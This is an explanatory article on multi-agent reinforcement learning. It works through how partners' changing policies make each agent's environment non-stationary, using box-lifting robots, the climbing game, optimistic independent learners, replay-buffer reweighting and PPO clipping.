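# Learning the Effect of Joint Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

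## How other agents' choices shape what each agent experiences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, such as robots in a shared warehouse, traffic lights at neighbouring junctions or teammates in a video game. The outcome of one agent's action then depends on what the others do at the same time. Since the others are also learning, their behaviour changes, so the same action in the same situation can lead to a different outcome later.

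Researchers deal with the influence of other agents in two broad ways. Some let each agent learn as if it were alone, treating the others as part of the environment. Others have the agents learn what their combined actions lead to, which takes more data and computation and requires a record of what every agent did. Whether the second approach produces better teamwork depends on how the other agents' choices affect what each agent experiences, which can be shown with a little mathematics.

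### Policies, values and joint actions

An agent's *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The standard model of a single agent, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

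The *action value*, or Q-value, $Q(s,a)$ is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values from experience alone. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent nudges its estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

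The term in brackets is the difference between what just happened and what the agent expected, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves to reduce that difference. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) note in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that the estimates converge on the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. But Q-learning was designed for a *stationary* environment, one whose transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time.

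A *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game, extends this model to $n$ agents. At each step every agent picks an action, and these actions form a *joint action* $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The *joint transition function* $P(s'|s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$ gives the probability of the next state, and each agent has its own reward function over states and joint actions. In most versions the agents choose simultaneously. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) points out that an agent therefore cannot adapt its action to what the others are doing at that moment.

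Work on cooperation often uses a partially observed form of the game, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) defines it so that each agent receives only a local observation of the state and all agents share one reward.

Many methods for such problems rely on *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde and colleagues, 2019) describes the typical arrangement, in which a *critic* (a learned value estimate used only in training) takes in all the observations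 and actions, while each policy takes in only its own agent's observations.

### Averaging out the others

Take agent $i$, and write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of all the other agents and $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)$ for the probability that they choose those actions in state $s$. If agent $i$ keeps no record of $a_{-i}$, the world it experiences has the transition probabilities

$$P_i(s'|s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\; P(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

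These are agent $i$'s *marginal dynamics*. The other agents determine the first factor in the sum, which changes whenever they learn. The second factor depends on properties of the environment, such as the weight of a load or the rules of a game. Agent $i$ observes only the result of the sum.

For example, two robots stand at opposite ends of a heavy box, and each can lift or wait. The box rises only if both lift. If only one lifts, the box tips and the team receives a penalty.

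| First robot | Second robot | Does the box rise? | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| lift | lift | yes | 1 |
| lift | wait | no | −0.5 |
| wait | lift | no | −0.5 |
| wait | wait | no | 0 |

Early in training, the second robot lifts with probability 0.2, so when the first robot lifts, the box rises with probability $P_1(\text{rises}|\text{lift}) = 0.2$. Later, the second robot lifts with probability 0.9, and $P_1(\text{rises}|\text{lift})$ becomes 0.9, although the physics hasn't changed. If the first robot logs only its own actions, it will conclude at first that lifting rarely raises the box and later that it usually does. Each conclusion is correct given how the second robot behaves at the time.

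The best action changes as well. If the partner lifts with probability $p$, lifting gives an average reward of $p - 0.5(1-p)$ and waiting gives $-0.5p$, so lifting is better only when $p$ is above 0.25. The first robot should therefore wait with the early partner and lift with the later one. If it lifts every time, its average reward still rises from −0.2 to 0.85 as the partner changes. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) state in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that an agent's expected return can change while both the game and its own policy stay the same, so the convergence guarantees of ordinary single-agent algorithms no longer hold.

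*Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) shows that the marginal dynamics are exact if the partners' policies depend only on the current state and stay fixed within an episode (one run of the task). Under these conditions, averaging the partners out leaves the probability of every trajectory of agent $i$, and its expected return, unchanged, whatever policy agent $i$ follows. While the partners' policies stay fixed, an agent that ignores them therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process and loses no accuracy. But the marginal dynamics can change between episodes, when the partners update their policies.

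### How far the marginal dynamics can move

There is a limit to how much trouble they can cause. Let the partners switch from $\pi_{-i}$ to $\pi'_{-i}$, and measure change by the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two probability distributions and runs from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). For a given state and action of agent $i$,

$$\sum_{s'} \big|P'_i(s'|s,a_i) - P_i(s'|s,a_i)\big| \;\le\; \sum_{a_{-i}} \big|\pi'_{-i}(a_{-i}|s) - \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\big| \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

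To get this, substitute the definition of $P_i$ on the left and move the absolute value inside the sum over $a_{-i}$. The last sum equals 1, because some next state must follow. So the marginal dynamics move no further than the partners' joint policy does. If the partners choose independently of one another given the state, their joint policy is a product, and exchanging the old policies for the new ones one partner at a time gives the more useful form:

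$$\|P'_i(\cdot|s,a_i) - P_i(\cdot|s,a_i)\|_1 \;\le\; \sum_{j \neq i} \|\pi'_j(\cdot|s) - \pi_j(\cdot|s)\|_1.$$

Malenfant proves the same result in total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance.

The box robots meet this bound exactly, so no tighter bound can hold for all tasks. The second robot's probabilities of lifting and waiting go from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.9, 0.1), an L1 change of 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. When the first robot lifts, the probabilities that the box rises or stays down change from and to the same values, so they also change by 1.4. By a similar argument, the average reward changes by at most the policy change times the largest possible reward. Here that limit is 1.4, and the average reward for lifting rises by 1.05.

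If the first robot waits, the box stays on the floor whatever the partner does, so changing the partner's policy has no effect on the box. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) measures how sensitive one agent's transitions are to its partner's policy. The measure, called *influence*, is the largest change in the transition probabilities per unit of change in the partner's policy, and it lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 for the box task and 0 for two robots that sweep separate rooms, since either can relearn its whole routine without affecting the other's transitions.

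The bound with the sum on the right-hand side requires partners to choose independently. Suppose a heavier box needs three robots, and each of the first robot's two partners lifts half the time. Both partners lift in a quarter of the rounds if they decide separately, but in half of the rounds if they start to follow a common coin flip. The first robot's lifts then succeed twice as often, even though neither partner's own policy has changed and the sum is therefore zero. In such cases, only the bound on the joint policy holds.

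Small changes also add up over an episode. Malenfant calculates that the total variation distance between the old and new trajectories can be as large as half the number of transitions times the L1 change per step. Over 100 transitions, an L1 change of 0.01 per step allows a distance of up to 0.5, where 1 means no overlap.

One way to reduce non-stationarity is to slow the changes in the partners' policies. In *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) quantify these changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the divergence between the partners' successive joint policies never exceeds $\delta$, one agent's transitions and rewards change by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\delta}$. They argue that non-stationarity comes from the learning algorithm rather than the game,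 so the algorithm can also limit it. As $\delta$ approaches zero, however, the agents stop learning because their policies can barely change.

Radanovic and colleagues studied how slowly a partner must change for an agent to keep up with it when the partner adapts in an unknown way. They measure this by *regret*, which is how much less reward the agent earns than the best fixed policy in hindsight. If the partner's changes from one episode to the next shrink as $T^{-\alpha}$ for some positive $\alpha$, where $T$ is the number of episodes, their algorithms bring the average regret per episode towards zero. If the changes need not shrink, no efficient algorithm can guarantee this, under a standard assumption about computational hardness. The agent in their setting knows the joint transition function from the start and sees the partner's policy after every episode, so this limit applies even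 to an agent with a perfect model of what joint actions do.

### Where the change comes from

People use the word "non-stationarity" for several different things, and learning from joint actions helps with only some of them.

The most familiar is that *partners learn*. Each update shifts the probabilities of their actions, and in a task with a threshold, a small shift can change another agent's best action. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) finds that in coordination games where both players learn by standard methods that consider only average reward, cooperation collapses irreversibly once the noise from a partner's learning crosses a critical level. The box task also has a critical level, a 0.25 chance that the second robot lifts. If unlucky updates push the chance below that, the first robot does better to stop lifting, and the second then learns that lifting is useless.

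*Partners also explore* by trying actions at random to find out what happens. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat call this alter-exploration in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, and list it separately from non-stationarity among the reasons why agents fail to coordinate. Say the second robot has settled on lifting but acts at random in a tenth of the rounds. It then lifts 95% of the time, and the first robot sees some failures even though neither robot's plan is flawed. These failures fade as random moves become rarer during training, so the marginal dynamics change although the partner's preference has not. The problem is worse in large teams, because with ten partners who each explore a tenth of the time, at least one is exploring in 65% of the steps.

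A third possibility is that partners *react* to what the agent does. Suppose the second robot copies whatever the first did in the previous round, much like the tit-for-tat strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its rule never changes, but the first robot's lift now succeeds only if it also lifted in the previous round, so the position of the box is no longer enough to predict the outcome. For partners who learn, *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* gives formal conditions under which an agent's environment loses the Markov property in this sense. Malenfant's remedy is to count the partner's memory as part of the state. In the copying example, adding the first robot's own last action would be enough, but in general a partner's memory is hidden, so the agent cannot observe the enlarged state. The success rate that the first robot observes for lifting also depends on how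 often it lifts. If it mostly waits, its occasional lifts fail, even though it would succeed every time if it lifted steadily.

Finally, *the world itself can change*. A gripper may wear out, the floor may get wet, or an operator may redefine the task. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva tested two such changes with a speaker agent, which sees the colour of a goal, and a listener agent, which must move to that goal guided by the speaker's message. They trained the pair for 40,000 episodes with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), a method whose critics take in every agent's observations and actions. Halfway through, they changed either the colours of the landmarks or the rule that decides which landmark earns the reward. After the rule changed, the learning curve soon diverged from that of runs without a change. The new colours had a subtler effect. There was no reason to expect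 that access to joint actions in training would protect the agents from a change in the task, and it did not.

The same experiment illustrates how hard it is to separate the sources of change using only the stream of rewards. A statistical detector that worked on a moving average of the team's returns flagged the new reward rule after about 104 episodes on average, but by then it had raised about 298 alarms while nothing external had changed. Exploration, chance and ordinary learning can produce such false alarms. The researchers' own detector, which filters the signal further, reduced them to about 11 but took about 251 episodes to flag the change. On unsmoothed returns, the detector caught the change in only one run of three. These figures are rough because each case had only three runs, but the gap between 298 and 11 is hard to attribute to chance.

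### What the joint action settles

An agent that records joint actions can estimate the joint transition function directly. The first robot can fill in the table above, and the entries hold whether its partner lifts 20% or 90% of the time. When the partner changes, the robot only has to revise $p$, not what it knows about boxes. The approach is appealing because it removes the drift caused by partners' current actions, whether those actions come from learning, exploration or a reaction.

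Conditioning on the joint action removes only the variation caused by the other agents' current choices. A worn gripper would still change the transition probabilities, and future rewards still depend on what the partners do next. Suppose that two robots must carry a box after lifting it, that the team earns 1 only if both carry, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. The joint action (lift, lift) always raises the box, but its value is 0.9 times the probability that the partner then carries. That value is 0.18 if the partner carries 20% of the time and 0.81 if the partner carries 90% of the time. The value of a joint action can therefore change as the partner's policy changes, even though the transition probabilities in this example stay fixed.

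Roy and colleagues' critic learns to match a target that includes the value of the next actions the agents' policies would choose, so the target shifts as those policies improve. Roy and colleagues make the common claim that value functions which take in all agents' observations and actions learn in a stationary environment, which is true of the transitions but not of this target.

When choosing an action, the first robot may know the whole table but not whether its partner is about to lift. It therefore has to weight the table's rows by its estimate of $p$, which gives the marginal dynamics again. But it can now update that estimate separately from the table. In a Dec-POMDP, $p$ is even harder to estimate because the partner acts on observations that the first robot does not have.

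All of this assumes that someone can see the partners' actions. Suppose nobody can, and nine in ten of the first robot's lifts succeed. The partner may be lifting 90% of the time, in which case it needs more training. Or it may try to lift every time with a gripper that fails in one round out of ten and needs repair. Both explanations predict the same outcomes and rewards whether the first robot lifts or waits, so it can't tell them apart from its own data, however much it collects. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the general point that when the same action in the same state brings different rewards, agents that learn only from their own actions can only attribute the difference to randomness in the environment.

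### Ways to respond to changing partners

The survey by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sorts learning algorithms into five increasingly sophisticated categories based on how they handle changes in other agents' behavior.

| Response | What the agent assumes about the others | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Their behaviour is stationary | Q-learning; fictitious play, which counts the others' past actions |
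| Forget | Their behaviour drifts, so recent experience matters most | WoLF-PHC, a relative of Q-learning that adjusts its learning rate |
| Respond to target opponents | They belong to a known type | Minimax-Q, which assumes an adversary who minimises the agent's reward |
| Learn opponent models | They follow strategies that the agent can learn, and switch now and then | RL-CD, which learns a model of the other agent's current strategy |
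| Theory of mind | They are modelling the agent in turn | Interactive POMDPs, which nest one agent's beliefs inside another's |

The difference between ignoring and forgetting can be large. Suppose that the second robot lifted in 90 of the first 100 rounds and then lifts with probability 0.2. Fictitious play averages over all past rounds, so the first robot's estimate of $p$ needs about 1,300 further rounds to fall below 0.25, and until then the robot keeps lifting and tipping the box. If it counts only the latest 100 rounds, the estimate falls below 0.25 after about 93 further rounds. However, a short memory makes estimates noisy when the partner is steady. The survey therefore also classifies algorithms by the partners they can handle (fixed, slowly changing or abruptly changing) and by what they need to observe, from the agent's own rewards up to advance knowledge of the full reward function.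 Most of the algorithms it covers assume that an agent can see what the others do.

Joint-action learners learn a value for each combination of actions and keep beliefs about what the others will do. They belong to the first category, algorithms that ignore change, because they record their partners' actions but treat their partners' habits as fixed. Learning what joint actions do is a separate ability from keeping up with partners who change.

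The more sophisticated categories try to provide the second ability, but Lin and colleagues identify two difficulties specific to them. First, an agent that infers a partner's policy from their shared history relies on data from many different versions of that policy. Second, if the partner is doing the same, each agent has to guess what the other is guessing, and this reasoning has no natural stopping point.

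### From accurate predictions to coordination

Designers of such systems want accurate predictions as a means to coordination, where agents choose actions that fit together, so that the team does better than its members would with unmatched partners. An agent can respond perfectly to its partner and the team can still do badly. If the second robot never lifts, the first does best to wait, and the pair earns 0 per round when it could earn 1. Radanovic and colleagues identify a class of tasks, which they call smooth, in which one agent that adapts well is enough to secure a fixed fraction of the best joint return. The box task is outside that class because the lifting plan fails completely when one partner never lifts.

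Roy and colleagues ran a small test of how much the mutual dependence itself slows learning. Two Q-learning agents stand on a chain of states and lose one point per step until they reach the end. They move only if both choose left or both choose right. In a second version, a hand-written module reads the first agent's choice and turns the second agent's action into "agree" or "disagree". Pairs with the module learned much faster, so a good part of the difficulty comes from not knowing what the partner is doing. But the module uses the partner's current action. Agents who choose simultaneously never have that information, so a learned model can only predict it.

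Such a model must also be learned from experience, and the joint actions that matter most may be rare in that experience. If each robot starts out lifting a fifth of the time, both lift in 4% of rounds. $N$ agents with ten actions each have $10^N$ possible joint actions, and most teams will never try most of them.

Modelling joint actions helps agents coordinate better than treating one another as noise only if two conditions hold. The agents must happen to try good combinations of actions often enough to learn from them, and they must predict one another's actions well enough to use the predictions. Treating the other agents as noise requires neither, and it loses no accuracy once their behaviour stops changing. The advantage of modelling joint actions therefore depends largely on what happens before the agents' behaviour settles, and on whether they settle on the right combination.

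## Learning as if the other agents were part of the environment

The simplest way to train a team is to give every member its own copy of a single-agent algorithm. Each of these independent learners stores values only for its own actions, and its teammates' actions affect it only as changes in the state or the reward. This saves a lot of memory. In an example from Matignon and colleagues, seven independent learners with six actions each store a total of 42 values per state, while a table of their joint actions would have $6^7$, or 279,936, entries per state.

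### What one update averages over

An independent learner applies the Q-learning rule from the previous section to $Q_i(s,a_i)$, the value of its own action $a_i$ in state $s$. The reward and the next state also depend on the other agents' actions $a_{-i}$, but the rule does not include $a_{-i}$, so the learner updates the same estimate whatever the others do. Suppose the first of the two box-lifting robots estimates the value of lifting at 0.4 and has a learning rate of 0.1. It lifts and the round ends, so the term with $\gamma$ is zero. If its partner also lifts, the reward is 1 and the estimate rises to 0.4 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.46. If its partner waits, the reward is −0.5 and the estimate falls to 0.31.

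Over many rounds, these updates produce a weighted average of past rewards. The latest reward has weight $\alpha$, the one before it $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and so on. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the last 20 lifts carry 88% of the weight. The estimate averages over both the partner's actions and the slightly different policies the partner followed during those lifts. A smaller learning rate smooths out more chance variation, but it also mixes in the partner's older policies.

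### Hunters that ignore each other

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) reports an early experiment that measured how much performance learners lose by treating each other as part of the environment in a task that needs two agents. Q-learning hunters chased randomly moving prey on a grid. Each hunter could move up, down, left or right, and saw prey only within a limited distance. In the joint version of the task, two hunters had to be in the prey's cell or next to it at the same time to capture it. The hunters received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every other move.

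Independent hunters caught prey much faster than hunters that moved at random. But with two prey on the grid, each hunter tended to head straight for one of them, and they failed whenever they picked different ones. Their results kept fluctuating during training. Hunters that could also see their partner's position started more slowly but ended up needing fewer steps per capture than the independent ones. Hunters that shared what they saw started even more slowly and ended up needing the fewest. The order was the same with only one prey, even though both hunters then had the same target. Tan suspects that the better-informed hunters learned to herd it.

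None of these hunters learned values for joint actions. They did better because the state included more information about the partner, so the experiment shows that ignoring a teammate's location hurts performance, but does not show whether ignoring its actions does too. The extra information also enlarged the state space, and sharing sightings made training worse when hunters could see only a short distance.

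*Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) compares independent and centralised Q-learning in a similar chase, small enough for every value to fit in a table, with agents of varying speed and stamina. Centralised learning had no consistent advantage and often did worse, even when the agents could see everything. One likely reason is that a joint table has many more entries to fill from the same amount of experience.

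### The climbing game

Averaging can lead a team to a poor choice even when it makes only one decision. In the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, agents A and B each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff listed for that pair of actions.

| | A: first | A: second | A: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: first | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B: second | −30 | 7 | 6 |
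| B: third | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A's average if B chooses at random | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |

The agents earn the most, 11, when both choose their first action. But early in training B chooses more or less at random, so A's first action earns −6.33 on average while its third earns 3.67, and A learns to prefer the third. The average rewards for B's three actions, taken along the rows, are −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67, so B learns to prefer its third action too, and the pair earns 5.

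From there the agents can improve one at a time. If A keeps its third action, B can raise the reward to 6 by switching to its second. A can then raise it to 7 by switching to its own second action. The agents stop there because the pair of second actions is a Nash equilibrium, a combination from which no agent gains by changing its action alone. The pair of first actions is also a Nash equilibrium, but an agent that switches to its first action alone receives −30, so both must switch at once to reach it.

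*Relative overgeneralisation* is the preference for a safe but inferior action because the better one scores badly when averaged over partners' actions. *Action shadowing* is the effect on the stored values, where the −30 lowers A's estimate for its first action until a worse action looks better. Matignon and colleagues define shadowing for equilibria, saying that one combination of actions shadows another if the lowest payoff an agent can get by leaving the second alone is below the lowest payoff any agent can get by leaving the first alone. In the climbing game, the pair of third actions shadows the best pair, because an agent that leaves the best pair can earn −30, while an agent that leaves the pair of third actions earns at least 0.

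If B splits its remaining choices evenly, A's first action has the highest average only when B chooses its own first action more than 65% of the time. Under the same assumption about A, the threshold for B is about 61%. So each agent must already choose its first action most of the time before the other has a reason to do the same. Once both do, they can explore a good deal without removing that reason. If B picks at random in a tenth of the rounds and chooses its first action in the rest, A's first action still averages about 9.3.

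In Matignon and colleagues' experiments, independent Q-learners found the best pair of actions in 16% of 500 trials, even with a carefully tuned exploration schedule. WoLF-PHC, which adjusts its learning rate to keep up with a changing partner, never found it. Adapting quickly doesn't help here because the third action is the best response to a partner that chooses at random.

### Optimistic updates

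Some independent learners avoid the trap by giving bad outcomes less weight than good ones, since a bad outcome may only mean that the partner chose badly. *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013) illustrates this with a landscape of joint rewards that has a broad, low peak and a narrow, high one. An agent that averages its rewards over a few random partner actions gets a noisy estimate in which the high peak disappears. If it instead keeps only the best reward for each of its own actions, the high peak shows up clearly.

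They tested this with an evolutionary algorithm that scored each action by its best result with several sampled partner actions. The broad peak was worth 950 and the narrow one 1,050. With one sampled partner action, the algorithm averaged 960 over 250 runs, close to the broad peak. With ten, it averaged 1,042 for the same total number of evaluations. Starting with ten and later dropping to two did best, with an average of 1,047.

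*Distributed Q-learning*, by Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), takes optimism to its limit. An estimate may rise but never fall:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\{\,Q_i(s,a_i),\; r + \gamma \max_u Q_i(s',u)\,\}$$

If the estimates start low enough and the agents try every pair in the climbing game, A's values become 11, 7 and 6, the best entry in each column. B's become 11, 7 and 5. Both agents choose their first action, although neither has any record of what the other did.

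Learning the value of each action isn't enough for agents to coordinate when two combinations of actions are equally good. Suppose that two agents receive a reward of 10 if both go left or both go right, and are penalized if they differ. Left and right then both have the value 10 for each agent, so one may go left and the other right. Distributed Q-learning avoids this by letting an agent change its preferred action only when another action's value rises above the best so far. The first time the agents receive 10, both adopt the actions they have just taken, and they keep them even if the other combination later earns 10 too.

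*Hysteretic learning*, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, lets estimates fall, but slowly. Write $\delta$ for the difference between the new target and the old estimate:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_u Q_i(s',u) - Q_i(s,a_i)$$

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i) + \begin{cases} \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0 \\ \beta\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0 \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \beta < \alpha$$

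With small learning rates, an estimate hovers around the value where upward and downward updates balance, which lies between the average and the maximum. For the climbing game, we can calculate how optimistic an agent has to be. If B chooses at random and $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$, A's three estimates settle near 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4, so its first action has the highest estimate. If $\beta$ is a fifth of $\alpha$, they settle near 3.6, 0.7 and 5.0, and the third action again has the highest. The top-ranked action changes when $\beta$ is one seventh of $\alpha$.

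*Lenient learning* starts out optimistic and becomes stricter with experience. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2023), in *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models*, set out a common version. The agent keeps a temperature $T_i(o,a)$ for each observation and action, and computes a leniency

$$l_i(o,a) = 1 - e^{-K\,T_i(o,a)}$$

where $K$ is a constant. It always applies an update that raises the estimate, and skips one that would lower it with probability $l_i(o,a)$. Each visit lowers the temperature a little. If $K$ is 1 and the temperature starts at 5, the agent at first takes account of fewer than one bad result in a hundred. If the temperature falls by 1% per visit, it reaches 0.5 after about 229 visits, and the agent then takes account of 61% of them. By that time the partner has, with luck, settled on a good action, and averaging does little harm.

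### Random rewards

All three methods treat bad outcomes as caused by the partner. When rewards are random, the environment causes some of the bad outcomes and some of the good ones. Suppose that in the climbing game, the reward when both agents choose their second action is 14 or 0 with equal probability, so that the average is still 7. A learner that keeps the maximum will eventually record 14 for its second action and never lower it, so it will prefer that action to its first, for which it has recorded 11.

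Matignon and colleagues tested a version in which the reward for that pair is randomly one of two amounts, averaging 7, and another in which other pairs also have random rewards. The table gives the percentage of 500 trials in which the agents settled on the best pair.

| Algorithm | Fixed payoffs | Partly random | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16 | not tested | not tested |
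| WoLF-PHC | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 7 | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 58 |

Hysteretic learners can handle some randomness because they can still lower an estimate, but their settings must be chosen carefully. With payoffs of 14 and 0 and a partner that chooses at random, the first action ranks highest for both agents only if $\beta$ is between about 7% and 14% of $\alpha$. If $\beta$ is lower, lucky rewards make the second action look best, and if it is higher, penalties pull the estimate for the first action down too far.

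The most successful method in the table, recursive FMQ (frequency maximum Q-value), also tracks how often an action produces its best reward. It weights the maximum reward by that frequency and the average reward by the remainder. If both agents keep choosing their first action, they receive 11 every time, so the value is 11. If both keep choosing their second, they receive 14 half the time, so the value is halfway between the average of 7 and the maximum of 14, or 10.5. However, the method works only for tasks with a single state.

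Nguyen and colleagues report that deep-learning versions of hysteretic and lenient learning also perform poorly with random rewards in a task where agents must carry objects together. Their agents, which combine the same ideas with a model of how people remember past decisions, learned faster and coordinated better in the settings the researchers tried.

Lauer and Riedmiller later proposed a method that in principle avoids all these failures. Each agent keeps a list of values for each of its actions, and all the agents pick the same position in their lists, so each position comes to represent a joint action that no agent can observe. However, the lists grow with the number of joint actions, which eliminates the saving in memory.

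### Old experience in the replay buffer

Large tasks have too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the values. The deep Q-network (DQN), the standard version of Q-learning with a neural network, keeps a *replay buffer* of past transitions and trains on random samples from it, so the agent can learn from each transition many times. This reuse is harmless for a single agent, because an old transition still shows correctly what the environment does. But an independent learner's transitions also reflect what its partners were doing at the time, so they can become outdated as the partners change their behavior.

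The buffer acts like the previous section's window of 100 recent rounds, but it is far longer. If it holds 100,000 rounds and the partner drops from lifting 90% of the time to 20%, a box robot that keeps lifting needs about 93,000 new rounds before it can tell from its data that waiting is better.

Foerster and colleagues proposed two remedies in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The first is to reweight old transitions. If the partners took actions $a_{-i}$ when the transition was recorded, its *importance weight* is

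$$w = \frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i}|s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i}|s)}.$$

Suppose the partner used to lift 20% of the time and now lifts 90% of the time. In 100 old attempts, the box rose about 20 times. Each success gets the weight 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each of the 80 failures gets 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The weighted record contains 90 successes and 10 failures, which is what the current partner would produce.

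The weights vary widely when policies have changed a lot or there are many partners. If ten partners are each 1.5 times as likely as before to choose their recorded action, the transition gets a weight of almost 58, and a handful of such transitions can dominate training. The method also needs the partners' actions and the probabilities of those actions under both their old and current policies. An agent that knows nothing about its teammates can't compute the weights, so the method suits centralised training.

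The second remedy is a *policy fingerprint*, a few numbers added to each observation that indicate how the partners were behaving at the time. Foerster and colleagues used the training iteration and the exploration rate. Two transitions that look alike but come from different stages of training then have different inputs, so the network no longer has to fit one value to both. When the agent acts, the network receives the current numbers. This works as long as the partners' behaviour changes smoothly with those numbers, and it doesn't require recording the partners' actions.

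Weng and Lee found that a similar idea had mixed effects in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. In this game, both players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting. All the agents shared one network and one replay buffer, and each saw only its own last action and those of its neighbours. On average over 30 runs, the more the agents explored in training, the less they cooperated afterwards.

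When Weng and Lee added the current level of exploration to each agent's input, cooperation improved slightly at low levels of exploration but fell below the original at high ones. Adding the stage of training helped only in a narrow middle range. With both inputs, cooperation stayed roughly steady however much the agents had explored. Foerster and colleagues used almost the same two inputs, so the result supports giving the network both. But the agents weren't fully independent, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma a good individual learner may defect for reasons unrelated to stale data.

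### Smaller policy steps

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts a policy directly and learns mainly from fresh experience, so staleness matters less. It also limits how far each update moves the policy. For an action $a$ taken after observation $o$, let $\rho$ be the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and let $\hat{A}$, the *advantage*, be how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO maximises the average of

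$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|o)}.$$

The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a good action had probability 0.5, raising its probability above 0.6 does not increase the objective further.

When every partner learns this way, the clipping may also limit how quickly an agent's environment changes. If all the ratios stay within $1 \pm \epsilon$, a partner's policy changes by at most $\epsilon$ in L1 distance per update, because each probability moves by at most $\epsilon$ times its old value and the old values sum to 1. By the bound from the previous section, $n-1$ independent partners can then shift an agent's marginal dynamics by at most $(n-1)\epsilon$ per update. The second box robot would need at least 13 updates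 to go from lifting 20% of the time to lifting 90%, which gives the first robot time to adapt. This may partly explain why independent PPO scores well on some benchmarks.

With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and ten partners, the bound is 2, the largest L1 distance possible, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Clipping also removes the incentive to move a ratio beyond the limit but doesn't prevent it, because an update for one observation changes the network's shared weights and can push another observation's ratio beyond it. Smaller steps don't change which actions the agents move towards. In the climbing game, they would still move towards their third actions, but more slowly.

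### When independent learners coordinate and when they collapse

Whether a team keeps playing a good combination of actions depends on how unpredictable its members are. *The Price of Paranoia* examines this in the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Hunting a hare gives a reward of 2 whatever the partner does. Hunting the stag gives 5 if the partner hunts it too and −5 otherwise, so it is better on average only if the partner hunts the stag more than 70% of the time. At exactly 70%, the two choices have the same average reward, but the reward for hunting the stag has a standard deviation of about 4.6, so a short run of bad luck can easily make a learner favour the hare.

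The theory predicts that learners who consider only average reward will lose cooperation this way, but the experiments don't show it. One comparison set the partner's noise at 0%, 20% and 40%, and these learners still hunted the stag more than 90% of the time. If 40% noise means the partner chooses at random in 40% of rounds, it still hunts the stag in 80% of all rounds, which is above the threshold. Learners who avoided risk hunted the stag only about 50% of the time, which fits the paper's other prediction, that caution backfires when the cooperative choice is the uncertain one.

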